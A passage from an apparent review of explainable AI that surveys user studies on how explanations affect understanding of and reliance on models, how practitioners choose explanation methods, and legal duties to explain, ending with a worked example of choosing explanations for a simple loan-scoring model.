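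Four groups each used a different version of the same screen. The white-box versions included a bar chart showing how the attributes added up to the decision, and the black-box versions left it out. In the interactive versions, people could change an applicant's attributes and see how the decision responded, while in the static versions they could only browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group saw just a list of the attributes. Everyone then answered twelve questions, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people couldn't rely on their existing beliefs about universities.

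| Version | Correct answers, out of 12 | Self-reported understanding, 1 to 7 | Minutes spent | Trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Black-box, static | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| White-box, static | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Black-box, interactive | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| White-box, interactive | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that interaction added about two correct answers and 4.75 minutes, and that the white-box display added about one correct answer. Their regression seems to count the control group, which got no explanation, as static and black-box, which enlarges all three figures. Among only the four groups that got an explanation, interaction added about 1.6 correct answers and 4.3 minutes, and the white-box display added about 0.7 correct answers.

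Only interaction raised self-reported understanding. People who saw the bar chart understood more but didn't feel that they did, perhaps because the chart made them aware of how complicated the model was. People with more technical experience rated their understanding higher but did no better on the quiz. None of the versions changed how much people trusted the model. Some people commented that they objected to a machine making such a decision at all, and a better explanation wouldn't answer that objection.

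The interactive black-box version amounts to a post-hoc, model-agnostic method. Its users answered more questions correctly than people who saw a static chart of the model's arithmetic, but Cheng and colleagues didn't report whether the difference was significant. One passage in the paper implies that participants could still use the screens during the quiz. If so, some may have looked up answers by entering the profile they were asked about.

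A quiz like this measures whether people understand the model. Other experiments measure whether people get better at the task itself, or whether they accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. People can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A loan officer who has memorized the lender's formula could still be unable to tell when it is wrong, because she doesn't know which borrowers repay. A colleague with long experience of lending might catch the formula's mistakes without knowing how it works.

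### Seeing inside the model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or all eight that the participants could see. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, while others saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed mainly in what they saw of the model.

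In the first experiment, 1,250 people looked at each apartment, guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. People guessed the model's predictions best when they saw the coefficients of the two-feature model, and seeing all eight coefficients of the larger model made their guesses worse than seeing none. Understanding the two-feature model didn't lead people to follow it more closely than others followed the eight-feature model whose coefficients were hidden. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for typical apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

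The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000, far too much for such a small home. People who saw the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

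The third experiment asked 1,000 people for their own estimates before telling them about the model. This time, seeing the coefficients made no difference to how well people corrected the mistake. The experiment also used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $600,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $800,000 has moved halfway toward the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. Attributing the hidden model's predictions to a human expert also made no significant difference to the average weight.

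Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that a screen full of coefficients kept people from noticing how odd the apartment was. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Once again, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less when there was no message, but the groups did not differ significantly when the message was shown.

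These results can be reconciled with Rudin's claim that readable models help people find faults, although they seem to contradict it. The researchers themselves designed the odd apartment by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue bathrooms. A developer with time to study a readable model can find such faults in advance, but a user who works through one case after another, with the same coefficients on the screen each time, may miss them. The experiments covered only laypeople and one kind of model, and estate agents might behave differently.

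### Which methods help people predict a model?

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared five explanation methods on two neural networks, one that predicted whether film reviews were positive and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. LIME, Anchor and the decision-boundary method are post-hoc. Anchor finds a rule that nearly guarantees the same output, and the decision-boundary method changes an input step by step until the output flips. The prototype method is ante-hoc because it replaces the network's last layer with a comparison to stored examples. The fifth method, a composite, combined the other four.

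The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. For forward simulation, they studied 16 examples and made predictions, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. For counterfactual simulation, they predicted first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The researchers chose equal numbers of cases where the model was right and wrong, so that someone who always predicted the true answer would do no better than chance.

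The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations. It groups the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
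| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant, and with twenty comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result. The margins of error are also wide, and LIME's true effect on tabular data could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The experiment had no control group, so practice may account for part of any gain.

An explanation can leave out what people need to predict a model's output. In one case, the model rated a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that result. Participants then had to predict the model's output for a version in which "teary" and other words replaced some of the original ones, including "bittersweet". The explanation didn't help because it applied only to reviews that contain "bittersweet". Participants needed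 to know which words the positive rating depended on.

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. The composite and LIME got the highest ratings overall, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. A developer who chose a method by asking users which explanations they liked could easily choose one that didn't help them.

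Ante-hoc designs don't consistently give the best results in these experiments. People found the apartment model easiest to predict when it had two features and they could see its internals, but seeing the internals of the eight-feature version made prediction harder. Hase and Bansal's built-in prototypes did best on counterfactual questions and worst on forward ones, while post-hoc LIME did best on tabular data. *Proto-lm* (2023), which builds prototypes into a language model, found that they helped people reproduce the model's outputs more often than a random baseline did, which is a low standard. The number of parts a person has to keep in mind and the kind of prediction she has to make seem to matter at least as much as whether the explanation is built into the model.

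### Learning the task

An explanation can also teach people something they can use when the AI is absent. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, treated such learning as a sign of cognitive engagement, on the grounds that people learn from information only if they think about it. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each experiment covered eight facts about food, with three questions for each fact. People answered one question before getting help, one with help, and one afterwards. The researchers measured improvement as

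(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

so that someone who rose from 50% to 75% would get 0.5, half of the possible gain. When a score fell, they divided by the score before instead.

In every experiment, a simulated AI helped participants with some of the facts. On other facts, participants only learned whether their answer was correct, with or without an explanation. The AI gave the same short explanations, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat.

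| Experiment | What the AI provided | Learning with the AI | Learning with correctness feedback | Learning with explained feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | A recommendation and an explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 (268 people) | The same, but only after people had given their own answer | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 3 (221 people) | An explanation without a recommendation | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

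All three AI designs helped people on the questions where the AI assisted, with improvements of 0.34, 0.39 and 0.42. Only the design without a recommendation taught them more than correctness feedback did. To benefit from it, people had to work out which meal the explanation favoured. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and got the same pattern of results. The paper gives the number of participants in this repeat as 270 in one place and 300 in another.

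The second experiment's result surprised the researchers because making people commit to an answer first had reduced over-reliance on AI in earlier work. They suggest that participants may have thought harder about their own knowledge without combining it with the AI's information. Participants also learned about as much from explained feedback without AI as from the AI's explanations in the third experiment. The successful design's only advantage over ordinary teaching is therefore that it also helps with the decision at hand.

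People who enjoy mental effort learned more from the explanation-only design (0.39) than people who don't (0.26). The AI was always right, so the experiments can't show what happens when people reason carefully from a wrong explanation. They also don't measure understanding of a model, because explanations such as a fact about avocados justify choosing a meal, and the simulated AI had no reasoning to describe.

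Some designs raise engagement without improving decisions. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tested six kinds of support for choosing meals for people with diabetes, with 18 participants for each. Asking participants to enter their confidence significantly increased engagement but not accuracy. Showing them the AI's confidence as well as their own increased both. When participants had first answered correctly but the AI was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer 46% of the time.

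### When people check the advice

Researchers use the term over-reliance for accepting AI advice that is wrong. Several experiments found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance, and some found that they increased it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people decide whether checking is worth the effort. In their view, the explanations in earlier experiments took about as much work to check as the task itself.

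They tested this with mazes, in five studies with 731 people. Each maze had four exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one connected to the start. It was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, an explanation showed the path as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so participants could find the error by following it.

| Study | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
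| 1 | Size of the maze | The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50) but not in the smaller ones |
| 2 | Form of the explanation | A list of directions ("left, up, right") led to more over-reliance than the highlighted path |
| 3 | How obvious the error was | When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to 0% |
| 4 | Payment for each correct answer | People over-relied less for 50 cents than for one cent |
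| 5 | What the explanation was worth to people | They valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow |

The written directions described the same path as the highlighted line, but they helped people no more than having no explanation. The 0% figure comes from only 15 people. In the smallest mazes, people could solve the problem without help, so an explanation helped them little.

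These explanations helped because anyone could check the answer against the walls of the maze. Participants didn't need to know how the AI searched for a path, and a different program could have produced the same line. An explanation can therefore help people rely on advice correctly without helping them understand the model. An accurate account of the model, meanwhile, may do little to help people rely on it correctly. For example, a feature attribution of −20 for high debt may describe a lender's formula exactly, but a loan officer can't use it to verify that this applicant would default, because that would take evidence about the applicant.

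### Explanation as a conversation

Letting people ask questions is another way to engage them. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, compared a chat window with a written report. Both used the same material, including LIME scores, counterfactuals and the effects of changing one feature at a time, to explain a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. The chat group chose questions from a list and saw one answer at a time, while the report group got all the answers at once.

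Participants predicted the model's outputs before and after the explanations. The two groups did about equally well before, but the chat group did significantly better after. Its members did not report understanding the model better or feel more confident in their final predictions. Cheng and colleagues had found that interaction raised both self-reported and objective understanding, so how interaction affects people's sense of understanding may depend on the design.

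Among people who used the chat, those who improved most asked more questions about individual features. They usually began by asking which features mattered most, while those who improved least more often asked first about the effect of changing a feature. Both groups rated the answers about changing a feature least useful, although those who improved most had used them heavily. The comparison can't show that these questions caused the improvement, since better learners may ask more questions.

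The analysis included only 107 of the 200 participants. Mindlin and colleagues excluded people they judged inattentive, including those who justified a final prediction by a made-up feature that the model didn't use. This criterion could also have excluded attentive people who had misunderstood the explanations. If the report misled more people than the chat did, the real difference between the groups may have been larger than the measured one.

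*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanations on loan decisions. Each of 306 people judged ten applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group received the advice without an explanation. The other four groups could also consult five explanation methods, each group through a different interface: a dashboard, a chat with fixed questions, a chat that referred to the features users had named as important, or a GPT-4 assistant that answered questions users wrote in their own words.

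The last two columns of the table cover cases where a participant's first decision differed from the AI's advice.

| Explanations through | Minutes | Correct final decisions | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with fixed questions | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
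| Chat about the user's own features | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. With the GPT-4 assistant, they kept their correct answer only 11% of the time, significantly less often than with the dashboard. Only the chat with fixed questions significantly increased how often people switched to the AI's right answer. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. On average, participants were right 64.5% of the time. As in the apartment experiments, they would have done better to accept all of the AI's advice.

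The test of whether people understood the AI better with the chat than with the dashboard found no significant difference, although the paper's abstract says that they did. On the objective measure, people with the GPT-4 assistant did significantly worse than people in the other groups with explanations, even though they spent the most time. They may have spent some of that time waiting, because the assistant made an average of 13 calls to the language model for each applicant.

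The objective measure also has a weakness. It compared the three features a participant named as most important for her own decision with the model's most important features according to SHAP, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. He et al. suggest that fluent conversation gave people an illusion of understanding, which would explain both the poor scores and the over-reliance. A direct way to test understanding would be to ask people to predict the model's decisions, as Mindlin et al. did.

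### Reasons written by a language model

More recent evidence also suggests that a language model's reasons can be too persuasive. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on a study by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In the study, 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals and received AI recommendations to pass or reject each one, with or without an explanation.

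According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, recommendations alone brought the evaluators' decisions closer to those of a panel of four experts, but this improvement disappeared when a language model added its reasons. The reasons had the strongest effect when the AI recommended rejection. Evaluators who read them passed fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but rejected substantially more that the experts would have passed. These two accounts come from a trade magazine and a digital agency, so they are weaker evidence than the study itself. The experts' view was also only a benchmark, since nobody can know at the time which innovations will succeed.

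The contrast with the mazes fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about effort. A line drawn through a wall is obviously wrong, but a well-written reason for rejecting a proposal can take as long to assess as the proposal itself. An evaluator in a hurry may assume the AI is right because it gave a reason.

### People who skip the explanation

Many of these experiments put the explanation on the screen or required people to open it. In the study by He and colleagues, for instance, chat users had to view at least two explanations for every applicant. Outside such experiments, people can ignore explanations and sometimes have a motive to do so.

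*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan. Participants played loan officers and divided a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low-risk and the other as high-risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

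Participants who earned a bonus when the loan was repaid were more likely to look at the predictions and less likely to look at the explanations, especially if they knew an explanation might mention race or gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender, so these participants weren't simply avoiding extra reading.

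*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) also reports that people who saw that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white became more likely to override its profitable recommendation. The explanations could change decisions, but people with a financial reason to leave the decisions alone tended not to look at the explanations.

A second experiment tested whether people recognise when an explanation would help them. An AI had labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent that time studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, participants now had grounds to disregard the label. Yet the amount they were willing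 to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers took them through the reasoning step by step, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

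## How practitioners choose a method

In most of these experiments, researchers chose an explanation method and then tested it on people. Data scientists in companies also choose methods, but studies of their work suggest they rarely test them on people.

### What organisations use

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described what their organisations had tried. Feature attribution was the most common type of explanation, usually as Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a global method, although some had studied them in research.

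The paper lists eight uses of explanations in deployed systems. Engineers received the explanations in five cases, and loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators received them in the other three. None went to the people affected by the decisions. In all eight cases, the organisations compared explanations by mathematical criteria, such as whether the attributions add up to the model's output.

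One organisation helps banks explain their credit models. The data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want. Risk analysts then review its Shapley values to see whether it relies on the features a person would use. The organisation found that LIME's explanations often didn't match human intuition, but was satisfied with Shapley values. This kind of review can expose a model that relies on something strange, but it is a risky way to choose between explanation methods, because a faithful explanation of such a model will look strange too.

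Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons why customers rarely saw explanations. Domain experts often disagreed with the explanations, some took too long to compute, and some could leak private information. Many organisations also had no clear idea what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that senior managers had promoted explainability strongly, but that it sometimes became a formality.

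*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. It asked about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method, and they could give several reasons for their choice. Feature attribution was again the most popular type, used by 24 of them, but they named 16 different techniques.

| Answer | Respondents, out of 34 |
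|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Compared the explanations with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 8 |
| Did not know how to check the quality of an explanation | 15 |

Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer.

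Only three survey respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal of their explanations. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports interviews with twenty finance professionals, including executives, developers and regulators, conducted between April and November 2025. Compliance mattered much more to this group. They treated accuracy and compliance as prerequisites, and saw a system without them as a liability however transparent it was. Cost and speed then determined what was practical, and ease of understanding affected whether people adopted the system. The two results are compatible because the survey covered the purpose of explanations, while the interviews covered how explainability ranked against other requirements.

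### Trusting the tool

Practitioners could reasonably save time by choosing a popular tool if its users could tell when its output pointed to a problem. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* with eleven data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a dataset about people's incomes, a trained model and an explanation tool. Six used a generalized additive model, whose curves are an ante-hoc explanation. The other five used SHAP on a different model with almost the same accuracy. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise.

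| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The age of some high earners was missing, and the average age of 38 stood in for it | 4 |
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit current incomes | 10 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 |
| Two features both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Twenty misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |

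Participants found 2.5 problems on average, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One participant noticed it and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Others trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features seemed to matter most. These people were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but just as confident in the explanations, and they considered the model just as ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all respondents thought it was ready.

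Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the task less demanding. This is some evidence for ante-hoc explanations, but the two tools also drew different charts, which may account for the result.

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, a later controlled experiment with 119 practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) found that access to such tools made people 17% less accurate about the data and the model. People with access also spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

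### When explanations conflict

Practitioners can check one method against another, but then they have to decide what to do when the two disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict.

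Most of the practitioners considered two explanations to be in conflict if they had different top features, ranked them differently, or gave a top feature opposite signs. Nearly all thought the numbers could not be compared across methods. By these criteria, most of the earlier attributions for the rejected applicant agree, yet none shows that a stable job does not help an applicant with a low income. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

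Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement directly. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of top features that two methods rank in the same position. For a model that classified news articles, it was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both scored the same patches of each picture.

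In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicted COMPAS risk scores. They could rely on either explanation or say that it depended. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that included it, but chose gradient × input in only 7%. They often preferred a method for its theory or because its paper was newer. Others said that one explanation matched their intuition, or that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. These reasons mostly reflect a method's reputation or the participant's expectations, and don't show which explanation described the model correctly.

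Fourteen participants said they encountered such conflicts in their work. Seven resolved them by personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite algorithm, and five had no method. Only two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, therefore represents 12 of 14 people.

### Published selection procedures

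Several groups have published procedures for choosing a method. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, created a question tree for AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), IBM's open-source collection of explanation methods. The first question is whether the explanation should be static or interactive. The next two are whether it should explain the data or the model, and whether it should be local or global. The user then chooses between a readable model, a post-hoc method and, for local explanations, a model that produces its own reasons. For post-hoc methods, the last question is what form the explanation should take, such as features or similar cases.

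Arya and colleagues illustrate the tree with a bank that wants to keep its existing loan process. All three people in the example want a static, post-hoc explanation of the model.

| Person | Remaining answers | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Local, similar cases | ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants |
| Rejected applicant | Local, features | CEM, which finds what a decision depends on having and lacking |
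| Bank executive | Global, surrogate | ProfWeight, which uses a complex model to train a simpler one |

The first question is of limited use because AIX360 concentrates on static explanations. More seriously, the tree has no question about access to the model. The toolkit's version of CEM needs the model's internals, so a lender that rents its model could follow the tree to a method it can't run. The suggestion for the loan officer is also doubtful. In the loan model, an applicant's closest match is someone with the same profile, who necessarily gets the same score. The match would show the officer that the model is consistent, but not what it bases its decisions on.

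The AIX360 tree inspired Speith to propose one of his own. He suggests first asking whether the system already exists and needs an explanation component, or whether the team can still design an explainable one. The answer determines whether ante-hoc methods are an option. Later questions would cover how a method works and what it produces. A question could appear on several branches, because one method can serve different purposes. He also suggests separate trees for different fields, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. He leaves building the tree to future work.

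Two other procedures start with what people want to know. *Questioning the AI* (2020), by Liao, Gruen and Miller, presents a bank of questions that users might ask, developed partly through interviews with designers at IBM. The categories include "why", "why not", "what if" and "how to be that". The last one fits the rejected applicant, who wants to know what would have to change for the lender to approve them. A counterfactual explanation suits that question, even if the designer prefers LIME or SHAP.

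*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, advises organisations to start by deciding which explanations to prioritise, based on the field, the use and the effect on the person. It distinguishes six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. A responsibility explanation, for instance, identifies who made the decision and whom to contact for a review. Feature attribution can't provide this information, even when it is faithful to the model.

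Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, put the audience first. They ask who needs the explanation, what it should explain, and how to deliver it. For "who", they distinguish developers, operators such as bankers and doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as customers. For "what", they compare methods by scope, by whether they explain a model's behaviour or its internal mechanisms, and by the access and resources they need. For "how", they consider numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

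In their table, Dhar and colleagues suggest counterfactuals for operators, validators and subjects, and surrogate methods, in which they include LIME and SHAP, for developers and validators. But in their worked example, they choose SHAP for a clinician, who is an operator. The clinician sees a patient's predicted risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, with a bar chart and a sentence naming the main factors. Dhar and colleagues say their table gives only starting points, and that good presentation should make up for the clinician's unfamiliarity with SHAP. However, their example was meant to support action, and the largest factor in it is a recent emergency admission, which a clinician can't undo. A counterfactual limited to treatable factors would fit that purpose better, although it still wouldn't show that treating them prevents readmission.

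None of these five publications reports an experiment showing that its procedure leads to better choices. The AIX360 and hospital cases are illustrations, and Dhar and colleagues leave validation to future work. To test a procedure, researchers could ask several teams to choose an explanation for the same model and audience, giving the procedure to only half the teams. They could then compare how well users understood the model with each team's explanation. Until somebody does this, the procedures are best treated as checklists for noticing neglected questions.

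### Access, cost and privacy

Before finishing any selection procedure, a team may find that it can't use most methods, for instance because it rents its model and can only send queries.

Cost can rule out further methods. According to Dhar and colleagues, LIME and Kernel SHAP often need hundreds of queries for one explanation, gradient methods need less computation, and mechanistic methods often need the most. Suppose a lender explains 10,000 rejections a month and pays €0.001 per query. At 500 queries per explanation, it spends €5,000 a month. If the model has thirty yes-or-no features, changing each feature on its own takes 30 queries per applicant and costs €300 a month. Testing every pair of changes as well takes another 435 queries per applicant, which removes most of the saving.

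Speed also affects the choice of method. One insurer in the study by Bhatt and colleagues wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow to use with customers. When the insurer ran it anyway, many of the influential customers turned out to be outliers who affected everybody's premium. Identifying them may help an engineer find odd records, but it explains little about a particular driver's premium. An explanation based on real customers could also raise privacy problems that a counterfactual about the driver's own record would largely avoid.

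### Legal duties to explain

The law can require an explanation, but it rarely specifies a method. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian credit case described earlier concerned the meaning of that phrase. According to Evite and colleagues, people can also contest such a decision, express their views and request human intervention, so an explanation should give them something specific to contest.

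The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A manual with global explanations might help a lender's staff under Article 13, but it wouldn't tell an applicant why she was refused.

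The 2024 text of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, so a lender should check the current timetable.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to be specific. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The refusal notice must therefore give a rationale, in the sense used earlier. If the loan model alone made the decision, the lender could cite high debt but not the missed repayments.

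The commentary on Regulation B doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a lender that wants the applicant to understand the decision has to explain more than the regulation requires.

Supervisors need evidence besides explanations. Financial firms told Bhatt and colleagues that every deployed model had to pass an internal audit. The US guidance they cited, SR 11-7, called for an assessment of whether the model was conceptually sound, continued monitoring, and a comparison of its predictions with actual outcomes. Explanations can help assess whether a model is conceptually sound, and sensitivity tests can show whether small changes to the input produce surprisingly large changes in the output. Comparing predictions with outcomes requires data that an explanation of the model can't provide, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans.

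### Choosing for the loan model

The lender owns the loan model, which is a short formula, and its developers can compute all eight scores in a moment. Access and computing time therefore don't limit the choice of method, which depends on what each person needs to know.

#### The rejected applicant

The applicant wants to know what she could change to get the loan. A counterfactual search finds such changes, and the lender can put the result in a letter: "Your score was 40, and we approve loans at 50. Without the high debt, it would have been 60. While your debt is high, no change to your income or job would be enough."

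The last sentence is accurate because all four profiles with high debt score 40 or less. It could also keep her from looking for a better-paid job in the hope of reversing the decision. A list of attributions would be less useful, because she couldn't tell from +15 for income and +5 for her job what to do. The letter should also state the amount at which the lender considers a debt high, so that she knows how much to repay.

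To test the letter, the lender could recruit people similar to its applicants and give half of them this version and half a notice that says only "high debt". It would then ask whether each of these people would be approved:

1. The applicant, if she paid off her debt and nothing else changed.
2. The applicant, if she paid off her debt but lost her stable job.
3. A friend with high debt and no high income, if he paid off his debt.

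The letter gives enough information to answer only the first case, and the answer is yes. For the other two, the correct response is that the letter doesn't give enough information to tell. The formula would approve the applicant with exactly 50 points and reject the friend with 40. Someone who answers "yes" to all three has read the letter but inferred too much from it.

#### The loan officer

A loan officer has to decide when to question the model's recommendation. She sees many applications, so learning how the model works is worth her time. The best choice is the scorecard itself, with the current applicant's points filled in and a short list of relevant facts that the model doesn't receive, such as missed repayments.

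Two of the published procedures suggest other methods. The AIX360 tree leads to showing similar applicants, and the table by Dhar and colleagues suggests counterfactuals for operators. Both could be reasonable for an opaque model, but here the exact formula is available and has only three terms besides the starting score. If the lender used an opaque model, a what-if tool with set exercises would be a better substitute than a single list of attributions, because the officer could compare what a stable job adds for applicants with different incomes.

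Officers should take the test without the scorecard on the screen so that they cannot look up the answers. They would predict both scores and decisions, and say how many points a stable job adds for an applicant with a low income. They would also say which decisions would change if the lender lowered the threshold to 40. The correct answers are zero points and three decisions. An officer who had learned the linear surrogate would get the question about points wrong.

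Another question would test whether she can criticise a recommendation by showing her an applicant with a score of 60 and several missed repayments in the file. A good answer would be that the model has not taken the missed repayments into account, so she needs to assess them separately. As in the test of the letter, the lender should include a comparison group without the explanation. Usage logs couldn't replace these questions, because an officer can open the scorecard for every application and still approve whatever the model recommends.

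#### The model validator

The validator has to find out whether the model works as documented for all applicants, not just a few examples. She needs a global explanation, and the most reliable one here is the formula and a table of all eight scores. She should get the scores by querying the deployed model, in case the software doesn't match the formula. She could then use loan records to check whether the people the model approves repay.

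A practitioner reviewing a model with thirty features can't check every profile. She can test a sample that includes rare combinations, look for suspicious features with more than one attribution method, and change those features to see whether the output responds as the explanations suggest. Agreement between the methods is not enough to approve the model.

Planted faults can be used to test whether her explanations help her, much as in the study by Kaur and colleagues. For example, the lender could secretly replace 10IJ with 10J in the deployed software, so that a stable job adds ten points for everyone. This would change the scores of two profiles, but the decision would change only for an applicant with a stable job and neither a high income nor high debt. The rejected applicant would still score 40, so checking her case alone would not reveal the fault.

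The lender should also include some unaltered copies of the model, because otherwise a validator who reports a fault every time would get a perfect score. To show that she understands a fault, the validator should say which applicants it affects and predict their scores before rerunning the model.
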